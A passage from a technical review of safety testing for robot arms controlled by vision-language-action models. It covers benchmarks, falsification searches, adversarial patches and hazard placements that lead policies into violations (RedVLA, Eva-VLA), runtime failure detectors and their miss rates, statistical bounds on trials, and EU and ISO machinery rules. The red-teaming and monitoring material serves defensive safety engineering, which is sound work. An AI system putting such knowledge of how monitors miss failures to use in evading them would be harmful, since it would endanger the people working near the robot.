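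The content of the demonstrations mattered more. After fine-tuning only on demonstrations without obstacles, π0.5 collided in 60.3% of episodes in the safety tests, compared with 75.7% without any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the obstacles from the fully trained version's tests, the arm went straight to its target instead of taking its usual detour. This suggests that the model was responding to the obstacles rather than just repeating a memorised curved path. Other testers could easily repeat this check.

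#### What simulated hands cannot show

A collision in these tests means contact, so an arm that misses a hand by 1 mm counts as safe. The 10% collision rate therefore does not measure how often the arm would come within 50 cm.

The moving hands follow programmed lines or circles and don't react to the robot. A real person might snatch a hand away, reach for the same block or lean in to see what the robot is doing. *LIBERO-Safety* acknowledges this limitation and adds that the simulator only approximates contact and doesn't fully capture hardware delays. The simulated images also can't fully reproduce changing light, reflections or motion blur, all of which affect how well a real hand can be detected.

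The main comparison also ran the policies without a runtime filter. That comparison can help choose a policy that will need fewer corrections near hands, but it can't show whether the whole system would keep its distance from a person.

### *ForesightSafety-VLA* and disturbed images

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures distance directly. Its benchmark has 66 simulated tabletop scenarios and 13 safety categories. In the boundary category, a violation occurs when the clearance to an obstacle, a table edge or a no-go zone falls below a minimum. This keep-out rule covers objects and zones but not people, because the benchmark leaves human-robot interaction to future work.

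Each limit has a warning band outside it. If the limit were 50 cm and the band 10 cm wide, an arm at 55 cm would add to a running safety cost without violating the limit. In one episode, the robot lifted a pot successfully but spent about 60% of the time in the warning band or beyond the boundary limit.

In the boundary scenarios, OpenVLA-OFT completed 39% of episodes without a violation. ACT, a smaller imitation policy, completed 16% and accumulated about twice the safety cost. Both rates were below the models' averages across all the physical categories, 42% and 20%. Only the heat category was harder, and it also depends on keeping a distance. Rules about the order of actions were the easiest.

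Over all the physical scenarios, 54% of failures by ACT, the less capable policy, included a violation, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-OFT's. Testers shouldn't assume that a policy that can't do its task will be harmless.

The visual categories cover lighting and materials, viewpoint, occlusion, and adversarial patches (patterns designed to mislead a neural network). Lyu and colleagues altered the images but not the physical scene, which isolates the effect of changing the policy's visual input. They tested five policies on ten scenarios at increasing levels of disturbance. The safety cost rose earlier and more sharply than when they varied the instructions, even before safe success collapsed. Safety deteriorated most at the two highest levels, the first of which added viewpoint changes and occlusion, and the second adversarial patches. Because each level kept the earlier disturbances, the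 results don't show how much occlusion alone contributed.

These disturbances are harsher than the new colours and lighting in ShieldVLA's tests. Even so, changes to the physical layout did the most damage. Ordinary rewording had little effect, but ambiguous or malicious instructions did considerable harm. *LIBERO-Safety* suggests that sensitivity to wording depends on the policy. π0.5 scored 84.7% at the easiest level and 83.3% at the level with paraphrased instructions, while another VLA, UniVLA, dropped from 46.7% to 22.0%.

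### Searching for failures

A fixed list of tests finds only the failures that somebody thought to look for. Falsification instead searches for a violation of the rule, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes it as showing that some starting state leads to one. Because falsification needs only one example, while verification has to rule out violations from every starting state, it works even with neural networks that are too large to verify.

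For the block-sorting robot, the tester would describe each simulated scene by a list of numbers θ, such as where the hand starts, when it reaches out, how fast it moves and how bright the lamp is. The search then solves

minimise over θ: min over t of [ d(t) − S(v(t)) ],

where the inner minimum is the run's robustness value, its smallest margin while the arm is moving. A simple search runs a batch of scenes, keeps those with the smallest margins and generates new scenes similar to them. It stops when a margin becomes negative or the budget runs out.

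Random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier runs. If one possible scene in 1,000 leads to a breach, 500 random runs have a 61% chance of missing every such scene. A search can do better by varying the scenes that came closest to a breach, because a run that clears the limit by 3 cm is a more promising starting point than one that clears it by 30 cm. It loses this advantage when the margin doesn't shrink before a failure. For example, if the detector misses one colour of glove and handles all the others perfectly, the margins from earlier runs can't guide the search towards that colour.

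#### Results on learned policies

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to find object orientations that made OpenVLA fail. OpenVLA's average failure rate was 23.5% with unchanged objects, 56.0% with random orientations and 83.0% with optimised ones.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, trained a simple model on completed runs to predict which scenes would fail. For each new test, one version of their method scored the candidate scenes by

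α × (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance from scenes already tested).

The weight α started near zero and rose to 0.85, so the search explored widely before concentrating on likely failures. On a single-object pickup task, the best version of the method raised the failure rate over random scenes from 35.6% to 65.3% for GR00T N1.6 and from 54.0% to 73.7% for π0.

Both studies counted failed tasks. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for safety violations instead. They placed a hazardous object in the scene, ran the policy, and found where the gripper came nearest to the object. They then moved the object 1 cm towards that point and ran the policy again. After at most ten moves, violations occurred in 64.9% of episodes with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5. On a real Franka arm, they put a knife on the target object or cups along the arm's route, and violations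 occurred in more than 80% of trials.

In these tests, more capable policies were easier to lead into a violation, whereas Lyu and colleagues found them safer. The difference probably comes from how the two studies chose their scenes. A search places the hazard where a capable policy will move the arm, and a weak policy may never get there. Fixed scenarios include many hazards that a capable policy can avoid.

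For the same reason, the result of a search is not a failure rate. The 95.5% shows that dangerous scenes are easy to find near ordinary ones, not that the robot would hit something in 95.5% of homes. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove safety either, since it may have missed dangerous scenes.

#### When an organised list is no better than chance

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically, injecting eight kinds of fault into simulated robots that affected perception, instructions, the scene, actions and timing. One fault delayed the commands to one arm by four calls to the policy. The method tried all 74 applicable combinations of task, policy and fault, but exposed safety problems about as often as random sampling of valid faults did.

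*FATE-VLA* supports the same conclusion. GR00T N1.6 failed 36.5% of the time on scenes chosen only to differ from one another, hardly more than the 35.6% on random scenes. The gain came from learning where earlier runs had failed.

An organised list still ensures that someone tests the robot's hardware, such as its brakes, as well as changes in appearance, such as a different tablecloth. Tian and colleagues also check that each fault took effect, because a test of delayed commands is invalid if the commands arrived on time. They obtained valid evidence for 63 of the 74 combinations. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but committed a violation.

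#### Adding people to the search

Researchers searched for hazards around simulated people before VLAs were common. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, varied a simulated factory worker's actions, starting with small departures from the normal routine. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (2021) searched for the smallest distance between person and robot and checked it against the protective distance in ISO/TS 15066. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) scored risk from distance, robot speed and estimated collision force.

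These methods included people but no VLA, so combining them with the VLA searches described above, which include no people, seems a natural next step. A hand that appears halfway through an action chunk would be a good test case, and *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) already has an AI agent propose changes like this, which alter the scene once during the run. Searching over the shapes of held objects would also be worthwhile, since *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found small shape changes that caused catastrophic failures.

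The search should run on the complete system with its filter on and use the simulator's true distances instead of the filter's estimates. It should also distinguish two kinds of breach. If the filter assumes that hands move at no more than 1.6 m/s, a breach with the simulated hand moving at 1.2 m/s reveals a fault in the system. A breach at 4 m/s only shows that the assumption matters, and the team must decide whether people at that table could move that fast.

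### Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the robot runs

No set of tests covers every glove, so it would help if the robot could detect unfamiliar situations and act more cautiously in them. A runtime detector calculates a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores, neither of which needs recordings of failures. The first measures how far the VLA's internal features z are from those in the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, whose standard form is

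D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ),

where μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes their spread. With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. The second score compares overlapping action chunks. If one chunk takes the gripper to the left of a box and the next, for the same moment, takes it to the right, the policy may be in trouble.

Researchers usually set the threshold using scores from successful runs. *FailureSpot* (2026) varies it during a run because normal scores also vary. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps it constant because an unfamiliar scene may slow the robot down. Step 100 of one run would then not correspond to step 100 of another.

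Like UNISafe's threshold, a threshold set this way limits false alarms but not missed failures. If the designer chooses a 5% limit, a successful run in familiar conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm. That limit isn't guaranteed in unfamiliar conditions, which are the reason for having the detector. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses detection when images or instructions differ from those used to set the threshold. Raising the threshold still reduces false alarms but increases missed failures.

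#### How well detection works

In *RedVLA*, Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on the violations their search had produced. It reads the internal features of π0 over time, and the robot halts when it raises an alarm. All the hazards were objects:

| Measure | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected, with at most 10% false alarms | 73.4% | 69.1% |
| Episodes with a violation, no detector | 90.9% | 98.3% |
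| Episodes with a violation, with halting | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of task success in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

This is a substantial reduction, but almost a third of episodes still had a violation, even on familiar tasks. The scenes were also full of hazards. If instead only 10 runs in 1,000 were dangerous, and the rates for familiar tasks applied to whole runs, the detector would catch about 7 of the 10 and raise up to 99 false alarms. As few as about 7% of its alarms would then be real.

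With so many false alarms, the first response should disrupt the task only slightly. The robot could slow down and widen its margin, and stop only if the alarm persists. Slowing down saves more space than the wider margin takes up. At 0.25 m/s with the margin doubled to 50 cm, the arm in the worked example needs 0.95 m, compared with 1.48 m at full speed.

If the system has lost the hand completely, no fixed margin is wide enough, and the earlier rules for hidden hands apply instead.

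Most of these detectors monitor the policy, which is the part the keep-out guarantee depends on least. The policy may look normal to a detector as it reaches for a familiar block, even while the filter's camera fails to detect a gloved hand beside the block. The filter's perception therefore needs its own monitor. The motion model also needs a monitor, which can be much simpler. The robot can make a test stop at the start of each shift and after picking up anything heavy, and compare the measured stopping distance with the calculated one.

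### A physical test that puts nobody at risk

Simulation can't reliably reproduce worn brakes or real glare, so the team eventually has to test the physical robot. Tsai and colleagues propose replacing a hot drink with water and a person with a padded moving obstacle, and varying the load, floor grip, clearance and stopping time. They also call for an independent emergency stop. If that stop or an operator prevents a collision, the team should record the run as a rescue, not a success.

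A procedure for the block-sorting arm could go as follows:

1. **Clear the area.** Everyone stays behind a barrier whenever the arm has power. The emergency stop acts directly on the brakes and shares no sensor with the filter.
2. **Measure stopping without an obstacle.** The team repeats this with an empty gripper, with the heaviest load at full stretch, and after several hours of work, when the brakes are warm.
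3. **Add a soft dummy hand and forearm on a motorised rail.** Force sensors inside the dummy record any contact. The rail brakes as soon as the arm has stopped, so that the dummy doesn't run into it.
4. **Raise the speeds in stages.** The team moves on only when every run at the current stage has met its predicted gap.
5. **Introduce the changes from the test matrix.** The team returns to the lowest speed for each change, tries it alone, and then tries combinations that nobody used while tuning the system.
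6. **Replay the worst scenes from the simulated search**, as far as the rail can reproduce them.

The separation formula predicts how much space should remain at each stage. The figures below assume that the filter expects a person to move at 1.6 m/s and brakes fully as soon as the dummy comes within the separation distance:

| Stage | Arm speed | Dummy speed | Distance at which braking is triggered | Predicted gap when the arm stops |
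|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 m/s | 0 | 0.70 m | 0.65 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 0.70 m | 0.45 m |
| 3 | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 0.94 m | 0.25 m |
| 4 | 1.0 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.48 m | 0.25 m |
| 5 | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 1.48 m | 0.03 m |

If the gap is smaller than predicted by more than the known sensing error, the arm reacted late or braked weakly. The team can find this fault at stage 2, where 45 cm should remain, instead of at stage 4. Stage 5 deliberately exceeds the assumed human speed and uses almost the whole margin, so a small sensing error could cause contact. The dummy must be soft enough that contact damages neither it nor the arm.

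A force reading from the dummy shows that contact happened and can be used to compare runs. Real tissue behaves differently from foam, so the reading is not direct evidence of injury, as Tsai and colleagues point out.

Foam may also look different from skin to a camera, so a system that always detects the dummy might still miss a person. The team can test this separately with the arm's power off. Cameras record volunteers at the table, wearing different gloves and sleeves, as they reach for blocks and hide their hands behind boxes. The team then compares the filter's estimates with motion capture to measure position errors and missed detections for real hands.

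The team can also replay these recordings to the filter while the real arm moves in an empty cell. The arm then has to avoid the recorded person, and the team can calculate every clearance from the recorded movements. This tests real braking against real human motion without exposing anyone to the arm. It doesn't show how people react when the arm moves towards them, so the first sessions with people present should run at a speed and load low enough that contact would be harmless.

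## How many trials are enough, and what a certifier accepts

A robot that breaches the limit in one of every eleven runs on average could, by chance, complete 30 runs of the dummy-hand test without a breach.

### What a clean series excludes

If each trial has a breach probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any p that would give such a clean series less than 5% of the time. The largest p they can't reject solves

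(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* gives the results for 20 and 50 trials, and the other rows follow from the same formula:

| Clean trials | Breach rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 13.9% |
| 30 | above 9.5% |
| 50 | above 5.8% |
| 300 | above 1.0% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

Each PACS result on a real arm comes from 30 runs without a failure, which rules out only failure rates above 9.5%. The main support for PACS is therefore its proof.

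*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that a team needs about 45 episodes without a breach to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. At 95% confidence the number rises to 59, or to 93 if one episode has a breach. *CORE-RL* also suggests adding episodes only while certification still looks achievable. That saves effort, but *Physical AI* warns that bounds for a fixed number of trials don't allow a team to stop whenever the results look good. A robot with a 5% breach rate has a 21% chance of completing 30 trials without a breach. If the team starts again after each failed series and reports only the clean one, its chance of passing within five attempts is 70%.

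### Three contacts in sixteen

When some trials end in a breach, testers can calculate an exact interval for the breach rate. In the physical trial by Agarwal and Raghunathan, the filtered arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes. The 95% interval runs from 4%, the rate at which three or more contacts would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 46%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For the unfiltered arm, which touched the object in 11 of 16 episodes, the interval runs from 41% to 89%.

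The intervals overlap slightly, but if the filter had no effect and all the episodes were independent, a gap this large would arise only about 1% of the time. The trial is decent evidence that the filter helps, but it gives only a poor estimate of how often the filtered arm makes contact.

According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), estimating a single rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials per condition. When two policies are compared over 20 trials each and their success rates differ by 18 points, the policy that scored lower still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one.

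### Trials that are not independent

Agarwal and Raghunathan's 16 episodes were four repetitions of four tasks. If one table layout happens to keep the arm away from the object, all four repetitions will probably be clean. In their simulations, they allow for this by averaging the episodes within each scene and treating each average as one sample. Their moving-hazard test has 3,744 episodes per method but only 17 scenes.

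Suppose a team runs ten trials with each of three gloves, and the glove alone decides whether the detector works. The 30 clean trials then amount to three independent results, which exclude only breach rates above 63%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point that support for a claim about new objects depends on the number of objects tested, and repeating trials with one object doesn't add to it. Likewise, to show that the system fails for fewer than 10% of new people, the team needs to test 29 volunteers without a failure.

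A bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions that the trials represent. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines performance as an average over environments drawn independently from a stated distribution. Suppose 3,000 bare-handed trials without a breach have ruled out breach rates above 0.1%. If one reach in 50 later involves a rubber glove that the detector never recognises, the glove could cause breaches in up to 2% of reaches, and more bare-handed trials would not have revealed this. Scenes found by searching for failures don't belong in the count either, because they aren't drawn independently from the stated distribution.

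### From trials to hours

Safety engineers usually state failure rates per hour. Römer and colleagues report that a successful PACS sorting run took about 33 seconds. At that speed, 30 runs last roughly 16 minutes. With no violations in that time, the runs exclude only rates above about 11 per hour. Machine-safety standards require rates around ten million times lower.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades protective functions from level a to level e. The grade depends partly on the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would leave the function unable to act when needed. A relay that has welded shut is a dangerous failure even if nobody is near the robot.

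If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ, the same rule of three as before:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper figure by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
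| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

For level d, one robot cell would have to run for about 340 years. A hundred cells could do it in about 3.4 years, but only if nobody changed the hardware or software in the meantime.

Engineers avoid this by calculating the rate from the parts. Suppose a stopping channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour), which a manufacturer can show by running 100 units for about four months without a failure. The designer installs two channels, either of which can stop the arm, and has them check each other once a day (T = 24 hours). Both fail on the same day at a rate of about λ²T, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If 2% of failures have a common cause that disables both channels, this adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total is well within level d, and almost all of it comes from common causes.

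A second copy of a neural network brings no such gain, because both copies make the same mistake on the same image. Separately trained networks may also share errors, as in the simulated car crash described earlier.

The calculation covers only cases where the function doesn't work as designed. It doesn't count a sensor that works as designed but can't detect a black sleeve, so the designer needs separate evidence that the sensor detects what people wear.

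### A small protective function around the policy

The older edition of ISO 10218 required level d, with an architecture that tolerates any single fault, for all safety-related control functions. The 2025 edition largely drops this rule, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The new edition lists the safety functions in an informative annex, with a default level for each. The protective stop and the reduced-speed function, which caps the robot at 250 mm/s or less, default to level d, while the emergency stop defaults to level c. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only level b. A designer can depart from a default by doing a more comprehensive risk assessment.

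The new edition also requires more than 20 safety functions for the robot itself, up from just a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The article predicts that every manufacturer will have gaps to fill.

The draft of ISO 10218 may relax the requirement for redundancy. In KEBA's interview *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), two of the automation company's safety specialists explained that a system could do without a fault-tolerant architecture if its dangerous failure rate was below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about 6.8 million hours.

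These requirements are another reason to use the separate stopping path described earlier. In the usual architecture for a robot with a learned policy, that path is a small protective function that engineers can analyse completely, from its rated sensors to the brakes. The policy gets no safety credit, meaning the safety argument would still hold if the policy always chose the worst possible action. Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell followed the same principle.

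This requires more space and slows the arm. A skeleton tracker without safety credit can signal the arm to slow down earlier, but it can't shorten the distance at which the safety controller stops the arm.

### An assurance argument for one cell

An assurance argument links a claim to its assumptions and gives evidence for each. For the block-sorting cell, the claim could be that the arm stops before any adult at this table can touch it, and that the function ensuring this fails dangerously less than once per million hours.

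The design uses two functions from the standard, a speed cap of 0.25 m/s and a protective stop. The stop must begin when anyone comes within 0.70 m of the moving arm, or within 1.20 m if the cell must also keep a 50 cm gap, assuming the reaction time, braking and margin from the earlier worked example. If the sensor detects only whether a zone is occupied, the arm has to work at the far end of the table while the person's hands are at the near end.

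| Assumption | Evidence before use | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Approach speeds in ISO 13855; recordings of people at this table | The tracker logs every faster approach, and the team reviews the distance |
| Only adults use the table | Access rules for the room | Staff report any visit by a child |
| The sensor detects every exposed body part | The manufacturer's data; tests with sleeves, gloves and reaches from behind boxes | A daily check with a test object; a stop if the sensor detects its own fault |
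| The arm reacts within 0.15 s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² | Measured stops with the heaviest load at full stretch | A test stop at each shift and after heavy lifts |
| The held object extends no farther than the safety controller assumes | A list of permitted objects, measured at their longest | A rated sensor or a mechanical limit on what fits in the gripper |
| The policy can't alter or bypass the stop | Inspection of wiring and software access; attempts to send forbidden commands | Checksums and an alarm for any change of settings |
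| A failed component stops the arm | Tests that disconnect each cable and simulate each fault | Automatic diagnostics |

The failure-rate limit for level d applies to the whole chain. If the sensor, the controller and the brakes each fail dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, each part is within the limit, but together they reach 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and exceed it.

Physical trials add modest but useful support to this argument by testing assumptions such as the braking rate. Recording each stopping distance gives more information than recording only whether the robot passed or failed. After 59 independent stops, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under the same conditions will be no longer than the longest one measured. The design should still leave room for longer stops, since up to 5% may exceed that distance.

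Deciding whether these assumptions are complete takes judgement, so someone outside the team should look for flaws in the argument, for example by asking what happens when two people sit at the table or a cleaner moves the sensor.

#### After a model update

If the new policy still has no safety credit, the team can recheck only the assumptions that the policy can affect instead of repeating the whole argument. For example, a model that has learned to pick up frying pans changes the load, the length of the held object and perhaps the harm that a sudden stop can cause. The team should also rerun its task tests, because someone may be tempted to disable the stop if the new policy triggers it twice as often.

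If the safety case relies on a learned component, retraining that component resets the count of clean trials to zero, because trials with the old weights don't test the new ones. *Physical AI* notes that changing the control rate or observation history also changes the system under evaluation.

### Law and standards in late 2026

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Under the Regulation, moving parts must stop or be unable to start if any component of a protective device is missing or fails. A filter that runs the policy's original action when its solver finds no answer, as Agarwal and Raghunathan's does, would be hard to defend as a protective device under that principle. The Regulation also treats the emergency stop as a backup, so a team can't use one in place of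 a function that detects people.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 became a harmonised standard under the old Directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions. A robot that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The new Regulation needs its own list of standards. In April 2026 the European Commission told the Machinery Expert Group (2026) that publishing the first decision under the Regulation was a priority. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission plans to publish its official guide in the fourth quarter of 2026, and that draft chapters dated 18 October are already available.

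#### Learned safety functions

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* allows machine learning in safety functions, but it requires a third party, called a notified body, to assess safety components that use it this way and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limits the assessment to the embedded system, so the notified body does not have to examine the whole robot under this procedure.

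It's less clear whether a network counts as "self-evolving" if its developer freezes the weights before sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) favours a reading based on what the system can do as well as when it learns, which may include frozen networks. A team that wants a frozen hand detector to trigger the protective stop should therefore plan for assessment by a notified body.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until it does, manufacturers won't know the exact wording of those requirements.

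The new law also provides that an AI system meant solely for automation does not fulfil a safety function, which seems to exempt a VLA that only sorts blocks. But its definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A VLA with no independent stop could meet that part of the definition. A VLA behind a rated stop, which is the usual architecture, has a much better case for falling outside it.

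International standards on the subject are less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (technical report TR 5469, 2024) describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for putting conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. A three-part specification, TS 22440, is to follow. Part 1 will set requirements, and Part 2 will give guidance on both arrangements. Part 3, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

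### What makers publish

Robot makers' reports vary in how much a reader can check. Neuromeka, a Korean manufacturer, gives unusual detail in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*. Its two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables on a live production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence, while workers came and went. The robot's policies and the monitor that detected people were both neural networks. The monitor stopped the arms when it estimated that more than 0.1% of an inner zone was occupied, and cut their speed to 70% when it detected something only in an outer zone.

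Neuromeka calls the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in 5 hours and 10 minutes, that rules out only failure rates above about one every 1.7 hours. In a one-cubic-metre zone, the 0.1% threshold is one litre, more than twice the volume of a typical hand, though the network may mark a region larger than the hand. A certifier would want to know the smallest body part that reliably stops the arms.

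Agility Robotics has described three ways its humanoid Digit 5 responds to people. The π0.7 paper describes only a simple joint controller beneath the model. That is reasonable for a paper about a policy, but a company that deploys the model near people has to supply the protective function itself. Before buying a robot to work near people, a company should ask which function stops it, at what performance level, with which sensor, and for what human speed and maximum load.

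### Can a learned component carry safety credit?

The argument for giving credit to learned perception is that, with conventional sensors alone, a robot at a shared table has to stop or keep its distance much of the time. Both the Machinery Regulation and TR 5469 already provide for learning inside safety functions. Parma and colleagues write that, since IEC TS 61496-4-3 was published in 2022, suppliers have started to offer certified systems that can track people in real time. They don't say whether these systems use neural networks, but any certified tracker would supply the distances that the filters in earlier sections need.

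A hand detector is also much easier to test than a whole robot, because developers can run it on recordings. Suppose hands enter the protected zone 60 times an hour and every missed hand counts as a dangerous failure. To stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours, the detector may miss only one entry in 60 million, and showing that takes about 180 million independent entries without a miss. If a rated sensor of a different type catches all but one in 1,000 of the hands that the detector misses, the detector needs only 180,000 such entries, which a large company could collect.

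Critics can reply that this calculation leaves out the main difficulties. The entries have to come from the same mixture of people, clothes and lighting as the real cell, and nobody can confirm that for clothes people will buy in the future. The two sensors must also fail independently, but a box that hides a hand from the camera may hide it from the radar too. Engineers can measure how often a worn relay fails at random, whereas a neural network fails every time it receives the wrong kind of image, and nobody can list those images in advance. Formal verification doesn't yet extend to networks that read camera images.

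These objections are strong enough to rule out credit for a VLA policy at present, since each new instruction can change what it does and the evidence has to be collected again after each update. They are weaker against a small, frozen detector with a single task, in a cell with fixed cameras and controlled lighting. Such a detector could reasonably receive limited credit, such as permission to shorten the stopping distance within bounds that a rated sensor enforces. The 180,000 entries would be a reasonable amount of testing for that permission, and the developer would have to repeat them after every retraining.
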